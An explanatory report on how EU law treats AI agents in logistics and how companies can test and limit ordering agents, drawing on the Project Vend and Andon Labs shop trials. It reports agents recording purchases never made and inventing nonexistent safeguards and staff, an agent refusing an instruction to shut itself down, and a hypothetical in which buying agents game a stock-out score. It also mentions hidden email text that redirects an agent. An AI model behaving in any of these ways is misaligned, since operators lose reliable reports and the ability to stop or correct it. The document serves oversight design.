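The company can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a dispatcher approve each offer, since the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a listed use is high-risk. The Act exempts software that only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, but it never exempts software that profiles people, and a reliability score for each driver is a profile. Splitting the work between two agents, one that scores drivers and one that sends offers, wouldn't help either, because the guidelines treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

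Under the same guidelines, software that rates Amazon's warehouse pickers by items per hour would be high-risk. DeepFleet, which directs robots, would probably not be, even if it raises the pickers' pace by bringing shelves faster. The guidelines exclude everyday operational decisions that don't materially change a worker's rights or obligations, and losing a two-second rest between shelves would be hard to count as a material change.

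Carrier selection is harder to classify because the entry covers people and an agent that ranks trucking companies is judging businesses, though many of those businesses are one person with one truck. The Commission's examples of the high-risk use include software that ranks self-employed lawyers by response time and ratings. A European version of C.H. Robinson's load matching could be high-risk for the same reason when it ranks owner-drivers who depend on the broker as an employee would on an employer.

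The Platform Work Directive covers some of the same software. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, such as courier apps, but not to a retailer that schedules its own warehouse staff. Platforms must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and must assess the effects of those systems at least every two years. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Anyone affected by such a decision can get written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

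The Directive goes further than the AI Act in one way, by letting a driver who has lost work demand an explanation and a correction. Most of the AI Act's duties cover how a company designs and documents its software.

### What high-risk status demands

The courier company's scoring software would have to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | What it means for the courier software |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the score could harm drivers, for example by penalising those who refuse unsafe jobs, and reduce that risk |
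| Data quality | Check that the training records are relevant and examine them for bias |
| Logs | Record events automatically, so that someone can trace why a driver stopped receiving offers |
| Human oversight | Let a person understand the score's limits, override it and stop the software |
| Accuracy and robustness | State how accurate the software is, and make it cope with faults such as a lost phone signal |

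The software's maker, or provider, must also keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Companies that use the software must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

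Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so a dispatcher could be as overloaded as the buyer with 20,000 order lines a day. The Act requires providers to make overseers aware that people tend to trust automated output too much, which is useful but doesn't give overseers more time to check each decision.

High-risk status also doesn't usually require an outside inspection. According to the amending regulation, among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the courier company's supplier would assess its own software. National authorities could ask for the documents afterwards, and providers must report serious incidents.

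### The dates after the 2026 changes

These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Standards and national authorities weren't ready, so lawmakers postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for Annex III uses, including task allocation |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

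Outside the public sector, a high-risk system is exempt if it was on the market before the requirements began to apply to it, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold or first used the first unit of that type and model before that date. A courier company could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that doesn't have to meet the requirements, if the provider first sold that model in November 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design since.

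It isn't clear how this will work for software that keeps learning. A provider that retrains the same model on fresh data every few weeks can argue that the design is unchanged. Replacing the underlying language model looks much more like a new design, though even that would depend on how authorities interpret "significant". The uncertainty matters because a company that wants to avoid the requirements has a reason to keep an old system running.

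### Does a stock planner fall inside?

The closest entry for a reordering agent is the one on critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, sets out three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

1. Its maker intends it as a safety component.
2. It helps manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
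3. The organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a member state has designated under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

An agent that reorders food or medicine fails the second condition, since neither is on the list. A medicine wholesaler's ordering agent would be outside the AI Act's entry even if a member state designated the wholesaler as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers food and health. Freight is not on the list either, apart from the management of road traffic.

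The first condition is harder to apply. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, provided these are unrelated to safety. That describes most stock planners. But the amendments also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If an agent stopped ordering insulin and nobody noticed, patients could be in danger. On a plain reading, that agent might well be a safety component, and only the list of sectors would exclude it.

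The Commission's draft, published two months earlier, is narrower. It requires the system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. One of its examples is an AI system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability, but concludes that the system isn't high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. An ordering agent's link to harm is at least as indirect.

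A stock planner comes closest to the entry when it works for a utility. For example, a city's water company that is a designated critical entity might use an agent to reorder the chlorine that disinfects drinking water. This would meet the second and third conditions. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would probably still fall outside the entry, because it buys a chemical and doesn't protect the waterworks, and because the company presumably has an alarm for low stock. Under the new wording, a lawyer could argue that a missed order endangers health. The final guidelines will have to deal with this conflict. The European Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

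A medicine agent could also become high-risk if its job changed. Ordering 500 boxes isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but an agent that decided which emergency patients got the last 50 boxes might fall under the entry for emergency patient triage.

The Act does impose a few duties on companies that provide or use ordinary planners. A company that uses one must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 changes it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If an agent writes to a salesperson at a supplier, the agent's provider must make sure the salesperson knows it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Neither duty covers the quality of the orders.

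### Hacked orders and bad orders

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, covers many companies that use planners. Its transport sector includes airlines, railways, ports and shipping companies, but not ordinary road hauliers. The directive also covers postal and courier services, food wholesalers and industrial food producers. Most small companies are exempt.

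These companies must manage the risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep operating when systems fail. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. An incident can be significant because it severely disrupts the service, causes the company financial loss or does considerable damage to others, so NIS2 covers economic losses that product safety law does not.

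But there has to be an incident, meaning an event that compromises the availability, integrity, authenticity or confidentiality of data or services. Consider four ways in which a food wholesaler could end up without baby formula:

- A criminal changes the stock records, so the agent believes the warehouse is full. This is an incident.
- A supplier's email contains hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction to cancel its orders. This probably is too, because an outsider has corrupted the agent's instructions.
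- The agent's cloud service fails for three days and no orders go out. This is also an incident.
- The agent reads accurate data, works as designed and orders too little because it has mistaken a lasting rise in demand for noise. Nothing has been compromised, so NIS2 probably doesn't apply.

The shelf is empty in all four cases. Most of the errors researchers found in simulated supply chains, such as ignoring goods already on order or overreacting to a typhoon warning, are of the fourth kind.

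The Critical Entities Resilience Directive may come closer to covering them. It defines an incident by its effect, as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. Designated companies must assess natural and man-made risks, take measures that include finding alternative supply chains, and report serious disruptions, normally within 24 hours. If a designated medicine wholesaler's own agent emptied its warehouse, the wholesaler would arguably have to report it. However, the Directive was written with hazards such as sabotage, pandemics and natural disasters in mind, and member states had until July 2026 to name the companies it applies to.

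### Who can claim for an empty shelf

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold or first used from December 9, 2026. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A person harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

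The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Only people can claim, not companies. If a defective driverless truck hits a family car, the family can claim for their injuries and the car. If it hits a van used only for business, the owners of the van and the cargo have to rely on other law.

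Now suppose a wholesaler's agent orders too little of an epilepsy drug for six weeks, and pharmacies run out.

| Who loses | Loss | Product Liability Directive | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Lost sales | No | Its contract with the software supplier |
| Pharmacy | Lost sales and staff time | No | Its contract with the wholesaler |
| Patient who buys a dearer substitute | €40 | No | Probably none |
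| Patient who misses doses, has a seizure and is hurt | Injury | Possibly | A negligence claim under national law |

The injured patient would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that orders too little in an unusual month may have made a reasonable mistake. The patient must also show that the order caused the seizure, although the pharmacy might have found the drug elsewhere or a doctor might have prescribed another. The Directive lets courts presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that it is likely.

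Missing evidence may be the larger problem. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for only six months, even for high-risk systems. A claimant under the Directive normally has three years to sue after discovering the harm and who was responsible. The Act does not require logs for ordinary planners, so the record of a bad order could be gone before a patient consults a lawyer. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposed law that would have made claims over careless use of AI easier.

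These laws mostly don't cover a shortage caused by a bad order. Someone physically injured may have a claim, and a company designated as a critical entity may have to report the disruption. Contracts between the companies govern ordinary financial loss, and they often limit what a software supplier has to pay.

### Should planners be left out?

Cost is one reason to leave stock planners off the high-risk list. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking it. That is trivial for a large retailer but might matter to a small grocer's software supplier. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act already asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Adding every stock planner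 would put many thousands more systems under requirements that weren't ready on schedule for those already listed.

Regulating planners because they use AI could also lead companies to use worse ones. The simplest order-up-to formulas are probably not AI under the Act. If a learned planner needed a risk file and a formula didn't, some companies would keep the formula, even where the learned planner would have kept shelves better stocked. Older kinds of planning software can cause shortages too, as one did with Nike's Air Jordans.

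Most bad orders also hurt the company that placed them. A shop that runs out of shampoo, for example, loses sales to other shops. When bad orders harm others, some existing rules apply whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. EU medicines law requires wholesalers to keep supplying pharmacies within the limits of their responsibilities. An EU directive on unfair trading bars large buyers from cancelling orders for perishable food from smaller suppliers with less than 30 days' notice.

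These points are convincing for shampoo but much weaker for medicine. The patient with epilepsy can't get the drug from another pharmacy if every pharmacy in the region buys from the same wholesaler, or if several wholesalers use the same agent and it makes the same mistake in all of them. The duty to keep supplying also applies only to results, so it gives nobody a reason to examine the agent until the drug has run out. Patients who then go without it have little chance of compensation.

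The AI Act's reasons for regulating infrastructure apply to medicine distribution. Its preamble refers to failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life, and a failure in medicine distribution could do both. The Commission can add uses to Annex III's existing areas if they pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. If it can show that medicine distribution does, it could add it without new legislation.

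A narrow addition would answer most of the objections about cost. It could cover only agents that place orders without a person's approval for designated wholesalers of medicine, and perhaps of staple foods. Member states should already have a list of these wholesalers, which handle enough stock that a few thousand euros for logs and documentation is a small sum for them. The gain would be modest at first because the wholesaler or its supplier would still assess its own agent, but a regulator investigating a shortage would at least have records to read.

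## Ways to test and limit a planning agent

No regulator in the United States or the European Union examines an ordinary ordering agent before a company switches it on, so the company has to design its own checks. It can test the agent in stages before trusting it with money, and enforce limits that hold even when the agent is wrong. The best-documented example of an agent buying real stock is the small shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

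### A shop run by Claude

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and secretly played the wholesaler.

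Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others did the same, and Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

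Anthropic and Andon Labs continued with newer models. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose and delivery dates moved back, but both became realistic. The stock system now showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the models had also improved and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling.

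When Anthropic installed a shop run by an AI agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses, giving a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco and putting Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café. Luna's money was down to $60,000 by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson,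 is happier with the vending machines, and told Fortune that he doubts people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

### Replay, shadow running and a small trial

The cheapest test is a replay, in which the agent places orders against past demand and software calculates what would have happened. Replay catches arithmetic errors, such as ordering the same goods twice, and repeating it shows how much the agent's decisions vary from run to run. It misses anything that depends on how people respond to the agent, such as price negotiations. A language model's training text may also describe the period being replayed. A model trained on accounts of the 2021 shortages could do well in a replay of that year and still handle the next shortage badly, so the company should also test the agent on invented crises.

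The next step is a shadow run, in which the agent sees live data and decides what to order, but a buyer places the real orders. This catches missing data, crashed calls and impractical orders. Mona, for example, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon's own account, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In a shadow run, the baristas could have removed the eggs from the order. Petersson recommends something similar for whole companies, with an AI running a "shadow copy" alongside the real business.

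Shadow running hides errors that build up over time. If the shop has a target of 20 bottles, with 7 on the shelf and 9 on the way, an agent that overlooks the 9 on the way asks for 13, while the buyer orders 4. The next morning the agent starts from the stock the buyer's order produced, so the surplus never piles up. The reviewer sees a gap of 9 bottles and has to work out what a month of such gaps would have done.

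A controlled trial lets the agent place real orders for a small random sample of products while the old system handles the rest. It reveals problems the other two tests can't, such as suppliers who deliver late or customers who push for discounts. It misses effects that appear only when the agent buys everything, and it can easily miss rare disasters. If one product in 1,000 gets a ruinous order each quarter, a one-quarter trial of 300 products has only about a one in four chance of including such an order.

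A trial can also look safer than the full rollout because people watch it more closely. Andon's staff could read almost every customer conversation at their seven vending machines (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025), but nobody could review 20,000 order lines a day that closely.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent places a ruinous order in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, where a run is one product managed for a quarter. It should first define "ruinous", perhaps as an order for more than a year's sales, or a failure to order that leaves the shelf empty for a month. Otherwise the people running the test may be tempted to excuse a bad result. The 3/N rule then gives the size of the test:

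3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 runs without a ruinous order

If one run goes wrong, the company needs about 4,700 runs with no further failures. That many runs are affordable in simulation. Amar's whole pilot cost less than $1 for at least 18 games with small models, so 3,000 such games would cost under $170. Stronger models would cost far more.

The mix of test runs matters as much as the number. Suppose the agent places ruinous orders only in crises, which make up 1 run in 50, and then only in 1 crisis out of 20. Its overall rate is 1 in 1,000. A company that tests it on 3,000 calm runs will not see the fault. If the company draws 3,000 runs at random, about 60 will be crises, and it will have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one ruinous order. Running only 60 crises would give about the same chance.

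The simulated crises have to differ, since 3,000 reruns of one typhoon test only the response to that typhoon. They could vary in which supplier fails, how long the failure lasts, whether a warning comes first and whether other buyers hoard. The simulator also has to slow deliveries when orders rise, or the agent will never face a shortage that its own orders made worse. The count of crises should start again after a change of model.

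Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a retailer with 20,000 products would expect 20 ruinous orders a quarter, so it needs limits as well as tests.

### Limits outside the model

Claudius's prompt stated that the storeroom held about 30 of each product and that Claudius should not order far more. But a prompt can't force an agent to comply. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot a policy it had written itself. Limits have to be built into the software that sends the order, where nothing the model writes can change them.

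*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* explains that a spending cap stops an agent's most expensive orders when its planning fails, but doesn't improve the planning. A limit on the size of each order doesn't catch many small ones. Mona, an AI agent running a café, placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A daily limit on orders to each supplier would have caught this.

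If an agent sends two $800 orders at once and the software checks each against a balance of $1,000, both pass. The software should set aside the first $800 before it checks the second order. Amar's software sets aside the cost of model calls in the same way.

A cap on order size can't raise an order that is too small, and it can block a large order that is right. In Amar's games with a fire at the supplier, the game's limits blocked the order-up-to policy's orders about seven times a game. Some of those orders exceeded the 60-unit truck limit because the policy was trying to refill the chain after the fire. A blocked order should therefore go to a person who can raise the cap.

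A company can require a person to approve every order above a set value. In the second phase Claudius had no access to payments and had to ask a person before each purchase, which is practical for one fridge. A larger company would require approval only for orders over, say, $10,000. This catches big mistakes a buyer can recognise, but it misses small ones and any order the agent fails to place. Mona missed its wholesaler's deadlines five times, and there was nothing to approve until the emergency orders that followed.

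The dollar value of a deal is also a poor measure of some risks. A product engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January. Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to agree to 400 pounds for $260, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. No sensible spending threshold would have flagged a $260 deal. The company could instead require approval for any new type of commitment, whatever its size.

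The approver shouldn't run on the same model as the agent. Anthropic made a second Claude agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive of Claudius's shop. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. Human review worked better at one of Andon's machines, where it stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms for a vending business.

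The last limit is a fallback, a simple rule such as the order-up-to policy that takes over when the agent fails to answer or breaks another limit. It keeps orders going after a crash, which would otherwise leave the shelf empty. It does not help when the agent places a wrong order that looks normal, because nothing triggers the switch. The order-up-to policy also has its own weaknesses. For example, it still counts a lost shipment as stock. The company should run the rule on a few products all the time, so that its settings are current when it has to take over the rest.

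### Logs and a way to stop

Logs let people find the cause of a failure only after it has happened, and only if the logs don't depend on the agent's own reports. In a test with about 25 Fortune journalists, an Andon agent called Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Checking supplier confirmations or bank records would have revealed the missing purchases days earlier.

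Agents can also invent the controls that people rely on. Andon found a GPT-5 agent describing a nonexistent purchasing tool that filled an Amazon basket and waited for a person to click the final button. Another agent named four employees on a pricing team that didn't exist and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. An auditor who relied on the agents' answers would have recorded both safeguards as real.

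Software can read logs faster than people, but Andon gave its automated monitors only short stretches of conversation to save money, and they often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true. Checking orders against stock counts and invoices is more tedious, but an agent's false statements are much less likely to go unnoticed.

Stopping the agent should not require its cooperation. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That may be the right response to a stranger, but it means operators must be able to stop the agent from outside, by cancelling its payment card and blocking its outgoing orders.

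Stopping an agent from placing new orders doesn't cancel those it has already sent. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent order $4 million a day too much. Staff notice after three days, and suppliers accept free cancellations for one day. The company can cancel the last day's surplus but is still committed to the other $8 million. Faster detection, longer cancellation terms, or holding each large order for a few hours before sending it would reduce that amount.

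In Andon's own worst case, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By the agent's own count, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. Andon was lucky that someone questioned the finances, after which the agent cancelled the orders and asked Andon for help. A spending cap would have prevented the agent from buying the truck but not from promising it, so the software should also refuse any sale below cost.

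### When one agent cheats

An agent can pass all these tests on its own and still behave differently in a team. Andon Labs noticed that the language of many of its models grew more grandiose as they exchanged messages, and in extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Other bad habits, such as cheating on a score, could also spread between buying agents.

A retailer might have 256 buying agents and score each on how rarely its products run out. One agent discovers that marking a product as discontinued removes it from the score. If 2 per cent of the agents would use this trick when working alone, and 40 per cent would use it after seeing another agent do so, then about 5 would cheat if kept apart and about 102 if they could all see the trick being used. Testing the agents separately would therefore make the problem look small.

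The retailer should therefore test the whole team with a planted cheat. It can also calculate scores from warehouse counts that the agents can't edit. If it finds a trick like this one, it should block the trick and remove any description of it from whatever the other agents can read.

Keeping agents apart has a drawback, because supply-chain agents did better when they all knew current customer demand. A sensible compromise is to share sales and stock figures but not the agents' notes or messages. Unrestricted conversation between agents went badly at Anthropic, where the agents Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

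### Stress tests and incident reports

One company's tests can't show what happens when a factory that supplies a whole industry closes. David Simchi-Levi of MIT, one of the researchers behind the agent bullwhip study, developed a stress test for this with colleagues and used it at Ford. It compares two numbers for each site in a supply chain. Time to recover is how long the site would take to return to normal after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the rest of the chain could keep meeting demand while the site is down. If the time to recover is longer than the time to survive, the chain will fail to meet some customer demand.

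Suppose a factory that makes an epilepsy drug needs eight weeks to recover from a fire, and wholesalers and pharmacies hold five weeks' supply. Patients would face a three-week gap. If a learned planner cuts stock by 12 per cent, as Amazon's did in its first trial, the supply lasts only 4.4 weeks and the gap grows to 3.6. In a trial run during a quarter without disruptions, the lower stock would have looked like a success.

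The usual calculation of time to survive also assumes that the company makes the best possible use of its remaining stock. The company would run out sooner if its agent over-ordered after a warning or sent goods to the wrong place. Repeating the calculation with the agent making the decisions would show how much sooner.

A company can apply the same test to the agent itself. The shop with 16 bottles on the shelf or on the way sells 4 a day, so its stock will last four days without a new order. If repairing the agent takes two days and a new order takes four more to arrive, recovery takes six days, and the shelf is empty for the last two unless the fallback rule takes over ordering.

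In 2020 Simchi-Levi proposed that governments require stress tests for critical supply chains, much as regulators test banks. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 provides for tests of the supply of strategic raw materials at least every three years, but these tests don't cover the software that orders the materials.

Incident reporting would let companies learn from one another's mistakes. Aviation offers a good model: since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. The OECD published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, but its use is voluntary, and a retailer whose agent mistakenly ordered a year's supply of a product has little reason to tell its competitors. Reporting confidentially to a trade body would be less embarrassing. Suppliers could report too, since they see the same strange orders from many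 customers.

### Standards from NIST, ISO and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its security controls to single agents and teams of agents, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents. That work concerns security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. It could help a supplier confirm that an order came from a retailer's agent, but it would not show whether the quantity was sensible.

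Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people. A medicine wholesaler could use it to record which patients a bad order would harm.

The framework from Singapore's IMDA is the most relevant to freight because its examples include an invented inventory figure and an unusually long delivery route. The published framework is voluntary and recommends introducing agents gradually. But none of these documents sets a required test for agents that place orders or choose carriers.

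Meanwhile, tools for building and running these agents are spreading. In September 2026 Andon opened a preview of Pion, the platform behind its shops, which gives agents access to email, phones and banking. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* gives companies a blueprint that includes guardrails. A large retailer doesn't have to wait for a standard, because it can write its own test into its contract with the agent's supplier. The test could require 3,000 runs without a failure, with crises that the retailer chooses and keeps secret from the supplier.
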